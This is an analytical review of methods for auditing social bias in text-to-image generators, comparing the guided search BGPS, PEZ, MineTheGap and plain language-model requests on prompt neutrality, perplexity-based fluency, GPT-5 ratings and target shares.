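Some of the BGPS prompts that Plitsis and colleagues print as examples of subtle bias aren't subtle. One describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being". A simple word list would catch "her", so either nobody filtered the examples or the filter missed an easy case.

A word list would probably miss the prompt about a person with "a cat sitting comfortably on their breasts", because it contains no gendered pronoun or name. Another prompt describes a person with a sculpture of a lioness and an "Angela Davis-style beret", a reference to the black American activist. Although her name is only used to describe a hat, it points to her race as well as her gender.

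Banning all names would go too far, though. The prompts for a "Vermeer-inspired artist" and a "Mozart-inspired artist" both name famous men, yet both produced an even split of men and women. A name's effect has to be judged from the generated images.

Prompts written by other methods can also give the attribute away. Girrbach and colleagues began every prompt with "a person" or an equivalent such as "someone" or "a colleague", and removed words for people and body parts from their list of objects by hand. Some of their activities still included the word "son", and those prompts produced only about 2% women. Their filter may partly explain that figure. It discards any picture showing both a man and a woman, so it would remove a mother with her son but keep a father with his.

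*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) gives stricter instructions to the language model that writes its prompts. The model must not name real people, and it must list the attributes it deliberately left open in each prompt. A checker could then compare each prompt with its list, which is easier than looking for any possible hint of gender.

Even a perfect filter for explicit words leaves much information about the attribute in the text. *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of classifiers that predict people's occupations from short biographies, deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then examined which of the remaining words the classifier used as proxies for gender. *TaCo* (2023), which uses the same collection of about 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, found that occupation alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy.

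### Where a cue ends and a stereotype begins

Whether "mechanic" gives the gender away depends on what counts as neutral. On a strict view, a neutral prompt tells the reader nothing about the attribute. Among real people who fit the description $s$, group $a$ should be as common as it is in general:

$$P_{\text{real}}(A = a \mid s) = P_{\text{real}}(A = a)$$

Hardly any job title passes this rule, and a prompt that mentions a saxophone fails too if most saxophonists are men. Any skew in the pictures must then come from the generator, but the rule excludes most of the prompts a bias search is meant to find. Generators learn their associations from captioned pictures of the real world, so the words that skew a picture will often carry some real information about the attribute.

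On a permissive view, a prompt is neutral if it could easily describe people of any group. Men carry pink things and women play the saxophone, so prompts that mention either are neutral, and a generator that draws only one gender for them has applied a stereotype. Plitsis and colleagues implicitly take this view, since they check whether a prompt states or clearly implies the attribute, not whether it correlates with it. Borderline cases require judgement. For example, some women have beards, but few people would call "a person with a beard" a neutral prompt.

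An auditor can test a prompt by adding the opposite attribute and checking whether the sentence still makes sense. "A male doctor committed to her patient's well-being" sounds like a mistake, whereas "a woman holding a saxophone" is ordinary. The auditor can then give the altered prompt to the generator. If it draws a woman with a saxophone on request but only men by default, the skew is in its defaults and not in what it can draw. *DIMCIM* makes this distinction. The beret prompt passes the test because a man can wear a beret in any style, so the test needs a separate rule for names.

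Two of the BGPS prompts that mostly produced black people show why passing the test doesn't settle what a skew means. One describes a "Baltimore police officer" and the other a "violent crime suspect" in a torn T-shirt. Neither mentions race, and a person of any race could fit either description. But Baltimore has a black majority, so mostly black officers might be a reasonable guess about the place. To judge that, an auditor would have to compare the pictures with the city's actual police force, because the target share alone doesn't provide that comparison. The suspect prompt names no place, and nothing in it could explain the result except an association between black people and crime.

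MineTheGap, the genetic search by Cohen and colleagues, uses no word filters. For each prompt, a language model writes variations that fill in what the prompt leaves open, such as a male nurse or an Asian nurse for "a photo of a nurse". CLIP then compares the variations with the generated pictures. The prompt counts as biased if many variations have no picture that matches them well, or many pictures match no variation. If the prompt said "a female nurse", the variations should all describe women, so showing only women would not make the prompt count as biased.

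To check this score, Cohen and colleagues ranked occupations by it and compared the ranking with US labour statistics on each occupation's majority group. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method still relies on the language model to identify what a prompt leaves open, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this model may itself be biased. If it associates police officers in Baltimore only with black people, a set of pictures showing only black officers will look unbiased.

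## Whether fluency matters, and how it is measured

A prompt that leaves gender and race open is still no use to an auditor who can't read it. Plitsis and colleagues treat readability as the main advantage of BGPS over PEZ. They measure it as perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model that neither search uses, and PEZ scores far worse. But perplexity is a crude measure of readability, and a language model's ratings of the same prompts partly conflict with the perplexity scores.

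### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose GPT-2 gives the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. The product of these probabilities is 0.0001, and its fourth root is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. A text in which every token was one of ten equally likely choices would have the same perplexity.

Replacing the last token with one that is 10,000 times less likely raises the perplexity of the four-token prompt from 10 to 100. In a 20-token prompt, the same replacement multiplies the perplexity by only 1.6, so a single broken word in a long, otherwise ordinary sentence has little effect on perplexity.

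### The scores for PEZ and BGPS

The table gives average perplexities from the December 2025 version of the paper, with Mistral 7B as the language model for BGPS. The fourth and fifth columns show BGPS at guidance weights of 10 and 100. The sixth gives PEZ's perplexity divided by each of the two BGPS figures, and the last gives the change in BGPS's target share when the weight rises from 10 to 100.

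| Target | Generator | PEZ | BGPS, λ = 10 | BGPS, λ = 100 | PEZ ÷ BGPS | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Original | 1,387 | 52 | 122 | 11 to 27 | 0.16 |
| Men | Fine-tuned | 2,703 | 51 | 90 | 30 to 53 | 0.13 |
| Men | DiffLens | 1,602 | 56 | 160 | 10 to 29 | 0.24 |
| Women | Original | 1,897 | 52 | 64 | 30 to 36 | 0.24 |
| Women | Fine-tuned | 1,964 | 52 | 64 | 31 to 38 | 0.03 |
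| Women | DiffLens | 1,773 | 50 | 98 | 18 to 35 | 0.02 |
| White | Original | 2,645 | 47 | 61 | 43 to 56 | 0.06 |
| White | Fine-tuned | 2,725 | 47 | 57 | 48 to 58 | −0.01 |
| White | DiffLens | 2,817 | 90 | 123 | 23 to 31 | 0.01 |
| Black | Original | 2,415 | 50 | 108 | 22 to 48 | 0.25 |
| Black | Fine-tuned | 2,427 | 49 | 96 | 25 to 50 | 0.02 |
| Black | DiffLens | 1,754 | 121 | 213 | 8 to 14 | 0.00 |

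Plitsis and colleagues summarise the gap as 26 times at a weight of 10 and 17 times at a weight of 100. The figure of 26 roughly matches the test for men on the original model, but no test at a weight of 100 gives 17. Across all the tests, the gap ranges from about 8 to 58 times. Plitsis and colleagues therefore understate the advantage of BGPS in most of the tests and overstate it in a few.

Perplexity also varies widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. For men on the original model at a weight of 100, the average is 122, with a 95% interval of ±35. With 100 prompts, that implies a standard deviation of about 180. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a few prompts with very high perplexity must be raising the average, and the typical prompt probably scores well under 122.

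Some of the minor figures look doubtful. In a separate test on six fixed occupations, the paper reports the same perplexity and interval for the search for men as for the search for women in all six cases. Two different searches are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one column is probably a copying error. Such errors don't threaten the basic result, because they are too small to explain a gap of eight times or more.

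### What a higher guidance weight costs

Raising the weight from 10 to 100 made the text less predictable in all twelve tests, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9. This is far below the factor of 19 that the scoring formula would allow for a 20-token prompt that goes from an even split to 90%. Most of the skew the search found evidently came from fairly ordinary wording.

The gain in target share from less fluent prompts varies widely. For women on the original model, perplexity rose by only 12 points while the target share rose by 24 percentage points. In six of the twelve tests, all on debiased models, the share moved by three points or less, so the odder wording had no benefit that these tests could detect. If perplexity rises on a debiased model while the target share stays flat, an auditor would do better to lower the weight again.

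Part of the loss in fluency comes from noise in the classifier's scores, not from the bias itself. When Plitsis and colleagues scored each candidate on a single noise sample at a weight of 100, the prompts for men had a perplexity of 188 on the original model and 216 on the fine-tuned one. Averaging over ten samples lowered these to 123 and 90 and also improved the target share.

Longer prompts also seem to limit the loss of fluency. Plitsis and colleagues relaxed the length limit for pictures of several people, where prompts averaged about 23 words instead of 13. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 increased the male share of faces from 0.64 to 0.78, but perplexity only from 52 to 58. In a longer prompt, the improbability that a given gain in the classifier's score can offset is spread over more tokens, so each token can be only slightly less likely. The scenes also differed, so length may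 not be the only reason.

On other generators, a higher weight does not always make the prompt less fluent. With DeepFloyd IF, raising the weight from 10 to 300 increased the male share from 0.71 to 0.91, while perplexity fell from 50 to 42. SDXL gave a female share of 0.78 at a perplexity of 70. A weight that ruins the text on one generator may be too low to have much effect on another, so each new model needs its own setting.

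The published prompts range from ordinary to garbled. Anyone might type "hipster barista, wearing a plaid shirt and serving coffee to a customer", which produced only men. An engineer with "thick-rimmed, transpherist specs" is still recognisable as a person in glasses. A prompt aimed at black people describes a scientist "rugbyging over a complex laboratory equation". Another published prompt has the same sentence with "ruminating" in place of "rugbyging", which suggests that the classifier pushed a piece of "rugby" into a sentence the language model already favoured. The resulting prompt provides some evidence of the generator's associations, but no user would write it.

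BGPS also produced "Scientist Republicans Trustees Association member", which reads like one of PEZ's prompts. The paper doesn't give the guidance weight used for each of these examples, so they don't show at what weight the text starts to lose fluency.

### Where perplexity misleads

Human-written prompts have higher, and therefore worse, perplexity than BGPS prompts. The fixed job list scores between 96 and 100, about twice the score of most BGPS prompts at a weight of 10. Taken literally, these scores would mean that BGPS produces more natural prompts than people do.

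A better explanation is that perplexity depends on things that have little to do with quality. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used a large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from carefully edited Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones scored lower. One ten-token sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 188, and the sentence before it scored 77. Joined together with their wording unchanged, the two scored 61.

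Punctuation also affects the average, which rose from 169 to 280 when Wang and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark. The job template is short and, as printed, has no full stop, whereas most BGPS prompts are full sentences that end with one. The template's short length and missing full stop could account for much of the difference between 96 and 50.

Short prompts may also inflate PEZ's scores. The paper doesn't report how long PEZ's prompts were, and the one it quotes as typical has only four words. But most short Wikipedia passages scored below 1,000, while PEZ's averages range from about 1,400 to 2,800. The comparison is rough, since the two papers may have used different sizes of GPT-2, but it suggests that PEZ's text is abnormal, while all the BGPS averages would be normal for short human writing.

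Repetition causes the opposite error. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, the text became absurd, but its average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the square of a word-variety score by the logarithm of perplexity. A short prompt that never repeats a pair of words has a variety score of 1, so the correction has no effect. Prompts of 13 words rarely contain repetition, so it matters less here than length and punctuation do.

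Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a text makes sense or does its job. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calls it a "weak proxy" for fluency and warns that a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In the BGPS experiments, prompts written with Llama 3.2 1B have perplexities as low as those written with the larger language models. But Plitsis and colleagues found that about a third of the Llama prompts mention text-to-image models, even though the instruction was to write only the prompt.

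### What GPT-5 made of the prompts

In the ICML version of the paper, Plitsis and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 rate the prompts for fluency, coherence and plausibility. On all three, GPT-5 rated the human-written job prompts above those BGPS produced at a weight of 10, the opposite of their order by perplexity. A general preference for machine-written prose can't explain that result.

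At a weight of 100, BGPS scored 2.80 for fluency and PEZ scored 2.64, a gap so small that it could be chance. The gap in coherence was about nine times as large, with BGPS at 3.20 and PEZ at 1.74. The paper gives no scale, sample size or margin of error for these ratings, so the size of either gap is hard to judge.

The fluency and coherence ratings probably reflect different faults. Misspelled or invented words make a sentence less fluent, and BGPS produces quite a few of them at the high weight, but the reader can still work out that the scientist is in a laboratory. PEZ's fragments don't describe a scene at all. Coherence matters more for an audit, because an auditor who can picture what the prompt describes can judge whether that description justifies images of only one group.

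In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) checked a different language-model judge, OLMo2 32B, against their own blind ratings of about 1,200 texts. On a three-point fluency scale, the judge and the human raters gave the same score in 1,004 cases and differed by two points in only 15. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.62, which is usually described as substantial. The same tests showed that perplexity is an unreliable guide to quality.

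This supports using such judges in general, but it doesn't validate GPT-5 on strings like PEZ's, which are shorter and much stranger than the texts Macocco and colleagues rated. A few dozen human ratings of the BGPS and PEZ prompts would be enough to check whether GPT-5 judges them reliably.

### A second test from prompt inversion

Prompt inversion provides separate evidence of what is lost by making prompts fluent. Kim and colleagues compared PEZ with Visually Guided Decoding, the method from which BGPS derives. They measured how closely the generated picture matched the target picture, and used BERTScore to measure how closely the prompt matched a human-written text for the target. BERTScore compares the words of two texts by their embeddings. The table lists picture scores for four collections and text scores for two of them.

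| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art | Text, MS COCO | Text, Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 16 | 0.538 | 0.687 | 0.622 | 0.743 | 0.795 | 0.777 |
| PEZ | 64 | 0.507 | 0.670 | 0.584 | 0.728 | 0.766 | 0.758 |
| Guided decoding | 16 | 0.484 | 0.650 | 0.482 | 0.700 | 0.847 | 0.802 |
| Guided decoding | 64 | 0.511 | 0.678 | 0.514 | 0.753 | 0.823 | 0.794 |
| Guided decoding with LLaVA | 32 | 0.573 | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.769 | 0.854 | 0.813 |

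At 16 tokens, PEZ matches the pictures better in all four collections but does worse on both text comparisons. So when both methods are limited to the same small number of tokens, readable prompts are less accurate. English uses some tokens for articles and prepositions, while PEZ can use every token for content.

The ranking changes as prompts get longer, because PEZ gets worse and guided decoding gets better. At 64 tokens, guided decoding leads on every collection except celebrity portraits. When each method uses its best length, PEZ still wins on three of the four collections, though by only 0.009 on everyday photographs. BGPS stops at 20 tokens in the main comparison, which may put it at a disadvantage unrelated to fluency.

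Guided decoding beats PEZ on three of the four collections when LLaVA, which accepts pictures as well as text, replaces the language model. Kim and colleagues report that it scores best on all four, but their table shows PEZ ahead on celebrity portraits, 0.622 to 0.546. The gain with LLaVA also doesn't come purely from better language, because LLaVA sees the target picture while it writes, and a bias search has no target picture to give it.

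PEZ's lead is largest on the portraits, which are the closest of the four to a bias search because both involve people's faces. Perhaps a name, or part of one, specifies a face better than any description of ordinary length. If so, a rule against revealing names would remove part of the lead.

The text scores are weaker evidence than they look, because text that sounds like a prompt seems to get a high BERTScore here whether or not it describes the right scene. Kim and colleagues also ran a version in which the language model chose the tokens without guidance from the picture. Its prompts matched the pictures badly, at 0.487 on AI art, but its text score was 0.791, higher than PEZ's.

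### Why an auditor would want fluent prompts

The simplest argument that fluency matters is that a skewed prompt does harm when people use it. Nobody will type "matplotlib tbody" to get a picture of a nurse, but a fluent prompt could turn up in ordinary use.

Neither perplexity nor GPT-5's ratings measure how often people write such prompts. A more direct test would compare the discovered prompts with ones people have entered, such as those behind the Lexica.art pictures. Some of BGPS's fluent sentences might be rarer in practice than a clumsy list of keywords.

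Fluent prompts are also easier to learn from. Kim and colleagues edited single words in inverted prompts and generated new pictures. Editing the prompts from guided decoding changed the season, the background or the number of objects in the pictures, but editing the PEZ prompt to ask for four wolves did not change the number of wolves. An auditor needs such edits to work, because changing one phrase and leaving the rest alone shows which phrase causes the skew.

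An auditor can also delete tokens from a gibberish prompt and measure the effect just as precisely. But learning that "kerala" matters and "tbody" doesn't in such a prompt gives little idea of what either would do in a sentence, because the effect may depend on the fragments around it.

The third use is training, and Plitsis and colleagues suggest adding the prompts that BGPS finds to the training sets of debiasing methods. Fluent prompts suit this better because they resemble the input the generator will get. Neutrality matters even more here, since training a generator to draw an even mix of men and women for a prompt that says "woman" would teach it to ignore its instructions.

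### What a fluent search can miss

The search favours phrasing that its language model tends to produce. Of the 32 example prompts that Plitsis and colleagues print from their searches for men and women, 24 contain "wearing", "holding" or "surrounded", words Mistral typically uses to describe a person at work. This makes biases that show up with clothes and tools easier to find than biases that depend on slang, spelling mistakes or a bare list of nouns. Plitsis and colleagues acknowledge that both the language model and the classifiers "can and do influence the generation of the prompts".

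Instructing a language model to write a polite, neutral sentence further narrows the range of prompts it produces. PEZ has no such instruction. Wen and colleagues report that the PEZ prompt that reproduced the blocked photograph of the Afghan girl wrongly associated her with the Taliban. A language model asked for a neutral description of a portrait would be unlikely to suggest that link, yet it evidently helped to reproduce the picture.

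Another of their prompts was supposed to capture only a painting style, so that users could apply it to tigers or to streets in Paris. It included "watercolor" next to "internationalwomensday", a hashtag that would seldom appear in a well-formed sentence. The hashtag may reflect an association between that style and posts about women, or something in the sample paintings.

Wen and colleagues note that the real words in a PEZ prompt often carry much of the information. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt included "campfire" and "milkyway" among the fragments. PEZ's output is therefore easier to interpret than its perplexity suggests, and an auditor can search it for leads even when it can't serve as evidence by itself.

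An auditor could therefore take a suspicious word from a PEZ prompt, put it into an ordinary sentence that doesn't specify the attribute, and generate new images. If the skew persists, the auditor has a finding that anyone can understand and reproduce. If it disappears, the effect depended on that particular string and matters mainly to someone attacking the generator. The obvious place to start would be the prompts meant to produce images of white people on the fine-tuned model, because PEZ clearly beat BGPS there with mostly neutral prompts.

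## Whether simply asking a language model does as well

A language model can write fluent, neutral-sounding prompts without any search. An auditor can ask it for prompts that leave gender open but should still tilt the pictures towards men, then generate the pictures to check. Language models learn stereotypes about who does which job and wears which clothes from human writing, and image generators learn many of the same associations from captions. A prompt based on one of these stereotypes will therefore often skew the pictures as expected.

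Asking a language model also requires no gradients, internal activations or classifier trained for a particular generator, so it works on a closed commercial service that returns only finished pictures. The bias-search version of PEZ can't run on such a service, and BGPS could only by generating thousands of pictures for each prompt. An auditor who asks for 100 prompts and generates ten pictures for each needs 1,000 pictures, no more than for measuring the bias of any other 100 prompts.

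### The plainest request

As a baseline, Plitsis and colleagues gave the language model a one-sentence instruction to write prompts that look neutral but subtly favour one group, and used no classifier. In the ICML version of the paper, these prompts produced a male share of 0.85 on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. That is higher than BGPS at a guidance weight of 10 (0.76) and slightly higher than PEZ (0.80), but lower than BGPS at a weight of 100 (0.91).

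The December 2025 version gave a much lower figure for this baseline, 0.67, which was no better than the 0.69 that Mistral reached when asked only for neutral prompts. The paper doesn't explain the change, but the experimenters probably asked for stereotyped prompts in the December version without specifying which group they should favour. The December tables contain twelve pairs of tests of the baseline, spread over three language models and six generators, with one test for men and one for women in each pair. In ten pairs, the male share in the test for men and the female share in the test for women add up to between 0.96 and 1.00, and in all twelve the two tests have the same perplexity. This would happen if the experimenters had scored one set of prompts twice.

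The results for women on SDXL fit this explanation. Asking for biased prompts lowered the female share from 0.39 to 0.21 in the December version but raised it from 0.25 to 0.50 in the ICML version. But the explanation isn't certain, because Mistral's results on the original and fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 don't fit it in the same way. The male share for neutral prompts on SDXL also rose from 0.61 in the December version to 0.73 in the ICML version, so the request can't be the only difference between the two.

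If the explanation is right, the December paper compared BGPS with a request that had no target, and 0.85 is the fairer figure. The same doubt applies to the December results for the debiased generators. The request gave a male share of 0.66 on the fine-tuned version and 0.43 on DiffLens, while BGPS reached 0.79 and 0.70 at its higher weight. Even this weak request exposed more of the fine-tuned version's remaining bias than the fixed job list, which gave a male share of 0.49. Much of that gain came from letting Mistral pick its own jobs and settings, since its neutral prompts already reached 0.59.

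The result also depends on which language model writes the prompts. On the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, neutral prompts from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B produced male shares of 0.55 and 0.53, close to the job list's 0.53. Mistral evidently tends to describe people the generator draws as men.

Guidance makes the prompts more biased but less plausible. GPT-5 rated Mistral's neutral prompts 3.76 for plausibility, close to the 3.80 for human-written ones. BGPS scored 2.82 even at the low guidance weight. The published ratings don't cover the prompts that Mistral wrote on request to favour a group, which an auditor would want to compare with those from BGPS.

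### Results on newer generators

The table gives the ICML results for four newer generators. "Neutral" means prompts from the language model alone, and "requested" means prompts it wrote to favour the target group. The BGPS column shows the best result, with its guidance weight in brackets. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts that reveal the gender.

| Generator | Target | Neutral | Requested | BGPS | Revealing, requested | Revealing, BGPS |
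|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Men | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.90 (300) | 2 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Women | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.64 (300) | 2 | 34 |
| SDXL | Men | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 (200) | 2 | 20 |
| SDXL | Women | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 (200) | 2 | 36 |
| Flux | Men | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.68 (5) | 4 | 0 |
| Flux | Women | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.53 (10 or 50) | 5 | 7 or 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Men | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.71 (100) | 3 | 7 |
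| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Women | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.36 (100) | 3 | 22 |

For men, prompts requested from a language model tie with BGPS on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and BGPS leads by 0.05 on SDXL, which is about the margin of error. For women, BGPS leads by much more on both generators. The requested prompts do better for both genders on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their leads on Flux are clear, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the lead for men could be due to chance and the lead for women is borderline.

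The table makes BGPS look slightly better than it should, because each BGPS figure is the best result from two to four weights, chosen after the results were known. Simply asking the language model involved no such setting to adjust.

BGPS's best results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL also come with many more prompts that reveal the gender. The ICML paper leaves unclear whether the female shares include those prompts. If they do, and every such prompt produced only women, the female share for the neutral BGPS prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 could have been as low as 0.45, practically the same as the requested prompts' 0.44. On SDXL, the equivalent minimum is 0.73, so BGPS beats the request there either way.

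The two methods produce prompts with fairly similar perplexity. The requested prompts score between 116 and 132 on all four generators, and the BGPS prompts score between 81 and 131 at the method's best weights on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Asking a model to slip in a stereotype seems to make its wording less predictable, much as guidance does.

### Whether a single noise sample explains the losses

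The runs on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored each candidate on one noise sample instead of the usual ten because computing power was limited. Plitsis and colleagues suggest that this may have limited BGPS's performance.

On the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, using one sample instead of ten lowered BGPS's scores by 7 points for men and 12 for women. Adding those losses back would give BGPS about 0.75 for men and 0.65 for women on Flux, compared with 0.81 and 0.68 for the request. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BGPS would score about 0.78 and 0.48, compared with 0.79 and 0.47. By this rough estimate, BGPS with ten samples would match the request on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and remain slightly behind it on Flux.

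There may also be another problem on Flux. Raising the weight from 5 to 100 should give the classifier much more influence, but the male share fell from 0.68 to 0.61. With a weight of 100 and one sample, the search beat the neutral prompts by 16 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but by only six on Flux. Perhaps activations from Flux's middle block, averaged over the whole picture, contain less information about the person in the finished image than activations from the narrow middle layer of the older models.

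The single-sample defence also partly supports simply asking a language model, because using ten samples would take about ten times as much computation per search, on models that are already slow to run. An auditor with the same budget as Plitsis and colleagues would currently do better to ask a language model for prompts.

### Groups that the generator rarely draws

Plitsis and colleagues also argue for BGPS on the grounds that simply asking a language model for prompts fails for under-represented groups. If the generator tends to draw men anyway, it is easy to write a neutral prompt that produces men and much harder to write one that produces women.

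The results only partly support this. Compared with neutral prompts, the request raised the female share by 16 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 25 on SDXL, 26 on Flux and 16 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For men, the gains were 23, 17, 26 and 28 points, in the same order. Asking therefore raises the female share nearly as much as the male share, but the female share starts lower and exceeds 50% only on Flux.

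BGPS raised the female share by 36 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 58 on SDXL, though revealing prompts may account for some of the increase. It raised the share by only 11 points on Flux and 5 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. So the argument holds on SDXL and probably on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the results on the two newest models don't support it.

There is less evidence on race and age. In the December tests for black people, the share of black people in images from requested prompts was 0.14 on the fine-tuned version and 0.20 on DiffLens. BGPS scored four or five points higher, which is within the margin of error, and both methods did worse than the job list. If the request didn't mention black people, this comparison is weak evidence anyway. For age, BGPS with a weight of 200 raised the share of old people on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.19 to 0.49, while perplexity rose only slightly, from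 66 to 77. That is a large gain for a group that rarely appears in the generator's images, but the paper reports no results from requested prompts for comparison.

A guided search should do better here because a language model that writes all its prompts in advance gets no feedback. If the model associates librarians with women but a particular generator draws them as men, the model will keep proposing librarians. BGPS would detect the mismatch after a few tokens and give more weight to other continuations.

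### Asking for more prompts and discarding the failures

An auditor can supply feedback with much less computation than BGPS by generating pictures for each prompt requested from a language model and keeping the prompts that worked. BGPS needs at least 20,000 passes through the denoising network for one prompt. The same computation would produce 200 to 400 finished pictures, depending on whether the second prediction at each step, made with an empty prompt, counts as a separate pass. That is enough to test 20 to 40 requested prompts with ten pictures each.

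Discarding failures should help a good deal, because the requested prompts vary so much. For women on SDXL, the average share was 0.50 ± 0.07, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.36 if all 100 prompts counted. Only around a tenth of that variance can come from judging each prompt on ten pictures, and the rest reflects real differences between prompts. If the shares are roughly symmetric around a half, the better 50 prompts must average about 0.75 or more. That average would probably fall slightly with new pictures, but it would still be far closer to BGPS's 0.83 than the published 0.50 is.

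Plitsis and colleagues don't report such a test. It would be a more demanding baseline than the one they used, and it would require almost nothing extra from an auditor, who has to generate the pictures anyway.

Screening can't reveal a bias if none of the language model's prompts trigger it. A model asked for prompts that favour men can choose mechanics and firefighters, which are already on every audit list. BGPS can do the same, but Plitsis and colleagues also ran it with the job fixed, so that it could change only the description. Mistral's neutral prompts about engineers produced 21% women, and BGPS found descriptions that produced 68%. For nurses, the male share rose from 40% to 61%. They didn't ask a language model for biased prompts in this test, so nobody knows whether its descriptions would have been as effective. For an auditor looking for unfamiliar biases, that comparison would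 be more useful than any of those in the table.

### MineTheGap: asking again after each round

MineTheGap, the genetic search by Cohen and colleagues, is intermediate between a plain request and BGPS. As with a plain request, a language model writes all the prompts, but MineTheGap selects prompts by the pictures they produce and then has the language model write more like them. It needs only the finished pictures, so it should also work on closed generators.

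The language model is Llama 3.1 8B by default, and the search works on a population of 15 prompts of at most eight words each.

1. Ask the language model for 15 varied prompts about people, objects, animals and places.
2. Generate 15 pictures for each prompt. Also ask the language model for 15 variations of the prompt, each filling in something that it leaves open.
3. Score each prompt by comparing its pictures with its variations, and select the five most biased.
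4. Ask the language model for two mutations of each selected prompt, which gives ten new prompts.
5. Add five newcomers that the language model writes from scratch, and return to step 2 with this new population.

The program keeps a separate list of the most biased prompts found so far and returns it at the end of the run. The program adds new prompts to keep the population from converging on one theme.

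A mutation moves the search to a new subject, for instance from a doctor to a dentist in a clinic. Variations only make the prompt more specific, and together they represent the range of pictures a person might reasonably expect.

To compute the score, the program uses CLIP to measure the similarity $S_{ij}$ between variation $i$ and picture $j$. With $N$ variations and $N$ pictures, the score is

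$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q_\alpha\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q_\alpha\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\Big)}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

A lower score means more bias. The first term in the numerator uses the best-matching picture for each variation, and the second uses the best-matching variation for each picture. $Q_\alpha$ is a low percentile of these best matches. Cohen and colleagues use the fourth smallest of 15, so a few odd variations or pictures can't determine the score. The denominator is the average similarity, which makes scores comparable across prompts about very different subjects.

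As an invented example, take two variations, "a female nurse" and "a male nurse", and two pictures, and let $Q_\alpha$ be the minimum. Suppose each picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the variation with the right gender and 0.24 to the other. If both pictures show women, the best match is 0.30 for "a female nurse" and 0.24 for "a male nurse", so the first term is 0.24. Each picture's best match is 0.30, so the second term is 0.30. The two terms average 0.27, which equals the average similarity, so the score is 1.00. If one picture shows a man instead, both terms are 0.30 and the score rises to 1.11. Cohen and colleagues report average scores of 1.013 to 1.021 for mined prompts, close to the biased case in this example.

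### How well the bias score works

Cohen and colleagues compared their score with US labour statistics for 40 occupations and found a correlation of 0.72. They used pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and variations that combined different genders and races. An earlier measure by Luccioni and colleagues reached 0.68. OpenBias, which has a language model propose possible biases and then questions a vision model about the pictures, reached 0.64.

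These differences are small. With only 40 occupations, the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.84. The result also depended on using CLIP. Two newer models of the same kind gave 0.63 and 0.62, and Cohen and colleagues chose CLIP because it did best on this test.

Labour statistics are an imperfect standard for judging bias in an image generator. About 84% of US social workers are women, but MineTheGap ranked social workers last of 40 occupations for bias, and therapists, 87% of whom are women, 34th. Most of the occupations it ranked as highly biased are done mainly by men. If the generator's general tendency to draw men offsets the stereotype in jobs done mostly by women, its images of those jobs will show a fairly even mix, and a low bias ranking would be correct even though most of the workers are women.

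The user study compared the score with human judgement more directly. Each of its 40 questions showed a mined prompt and a random prompt from the language model, with 15 pictures for each, and 30 people chose the set that looked less biased. A majority chose the mined prompt's pictures as less biased in only four questions. The difference in score between the two prompts correlated at 0.71 with the fraction of people who chose each one. That correlation was highest at the percentile Cohen and colleagues use throughout, so it may somewhat overstate the agreement if they picked the percentile with the study in mind.

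The participants judged variety in anything the prompt left open, which includes much more than gender or race. Most of the biases the search finds concern settings and nature. One mined prompt always produced a dog on a field of grass, and words like "field" and "forest" recur in the most biased prompts.

To look for social bias, an auditor has to change the instructions so that every prompt describes a person and the variations differ in gender, race and age. Cohen and colleagues used this approach to find prompts for which Flux generated only male scientists and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated only white toddlers with light hair. They present these as examples and don't report how often such a targeted search succeeds or what target shares it reaches.

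### Whether the extra rounds pay off

Cohen and colleagues also compared the genetic search with repeatedly asking a language model for prompts. The model wrote 15 fresh prompts in each of 25 rounds, with no selection or mutation, and the program kept the best score so far. On average over ten runs on each of four generators, the genetic search found more strongly biased prompts throughout. However, the model was asked only for varied prompts, so the comparison shows that selection beats undirected asking, a weaker baseline than telling the model to favour a particular group.

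Having some selection matters more than the exact mixture of prompts. Five mixtures of selected prompts, mutations and new prompts gave similar final scores, though the mixture with the most new prompts did worst on all four generators. On Flux, the best mixture had no new prompts.

Replacing Llama with either of two other language models produced fairly similar prompts, closer to one another than to captions that people had written for photographs. The results therefore didn't depend much on which of the three models was used, but this also suggests that an auditor can't find what one model misses just by switching to another.

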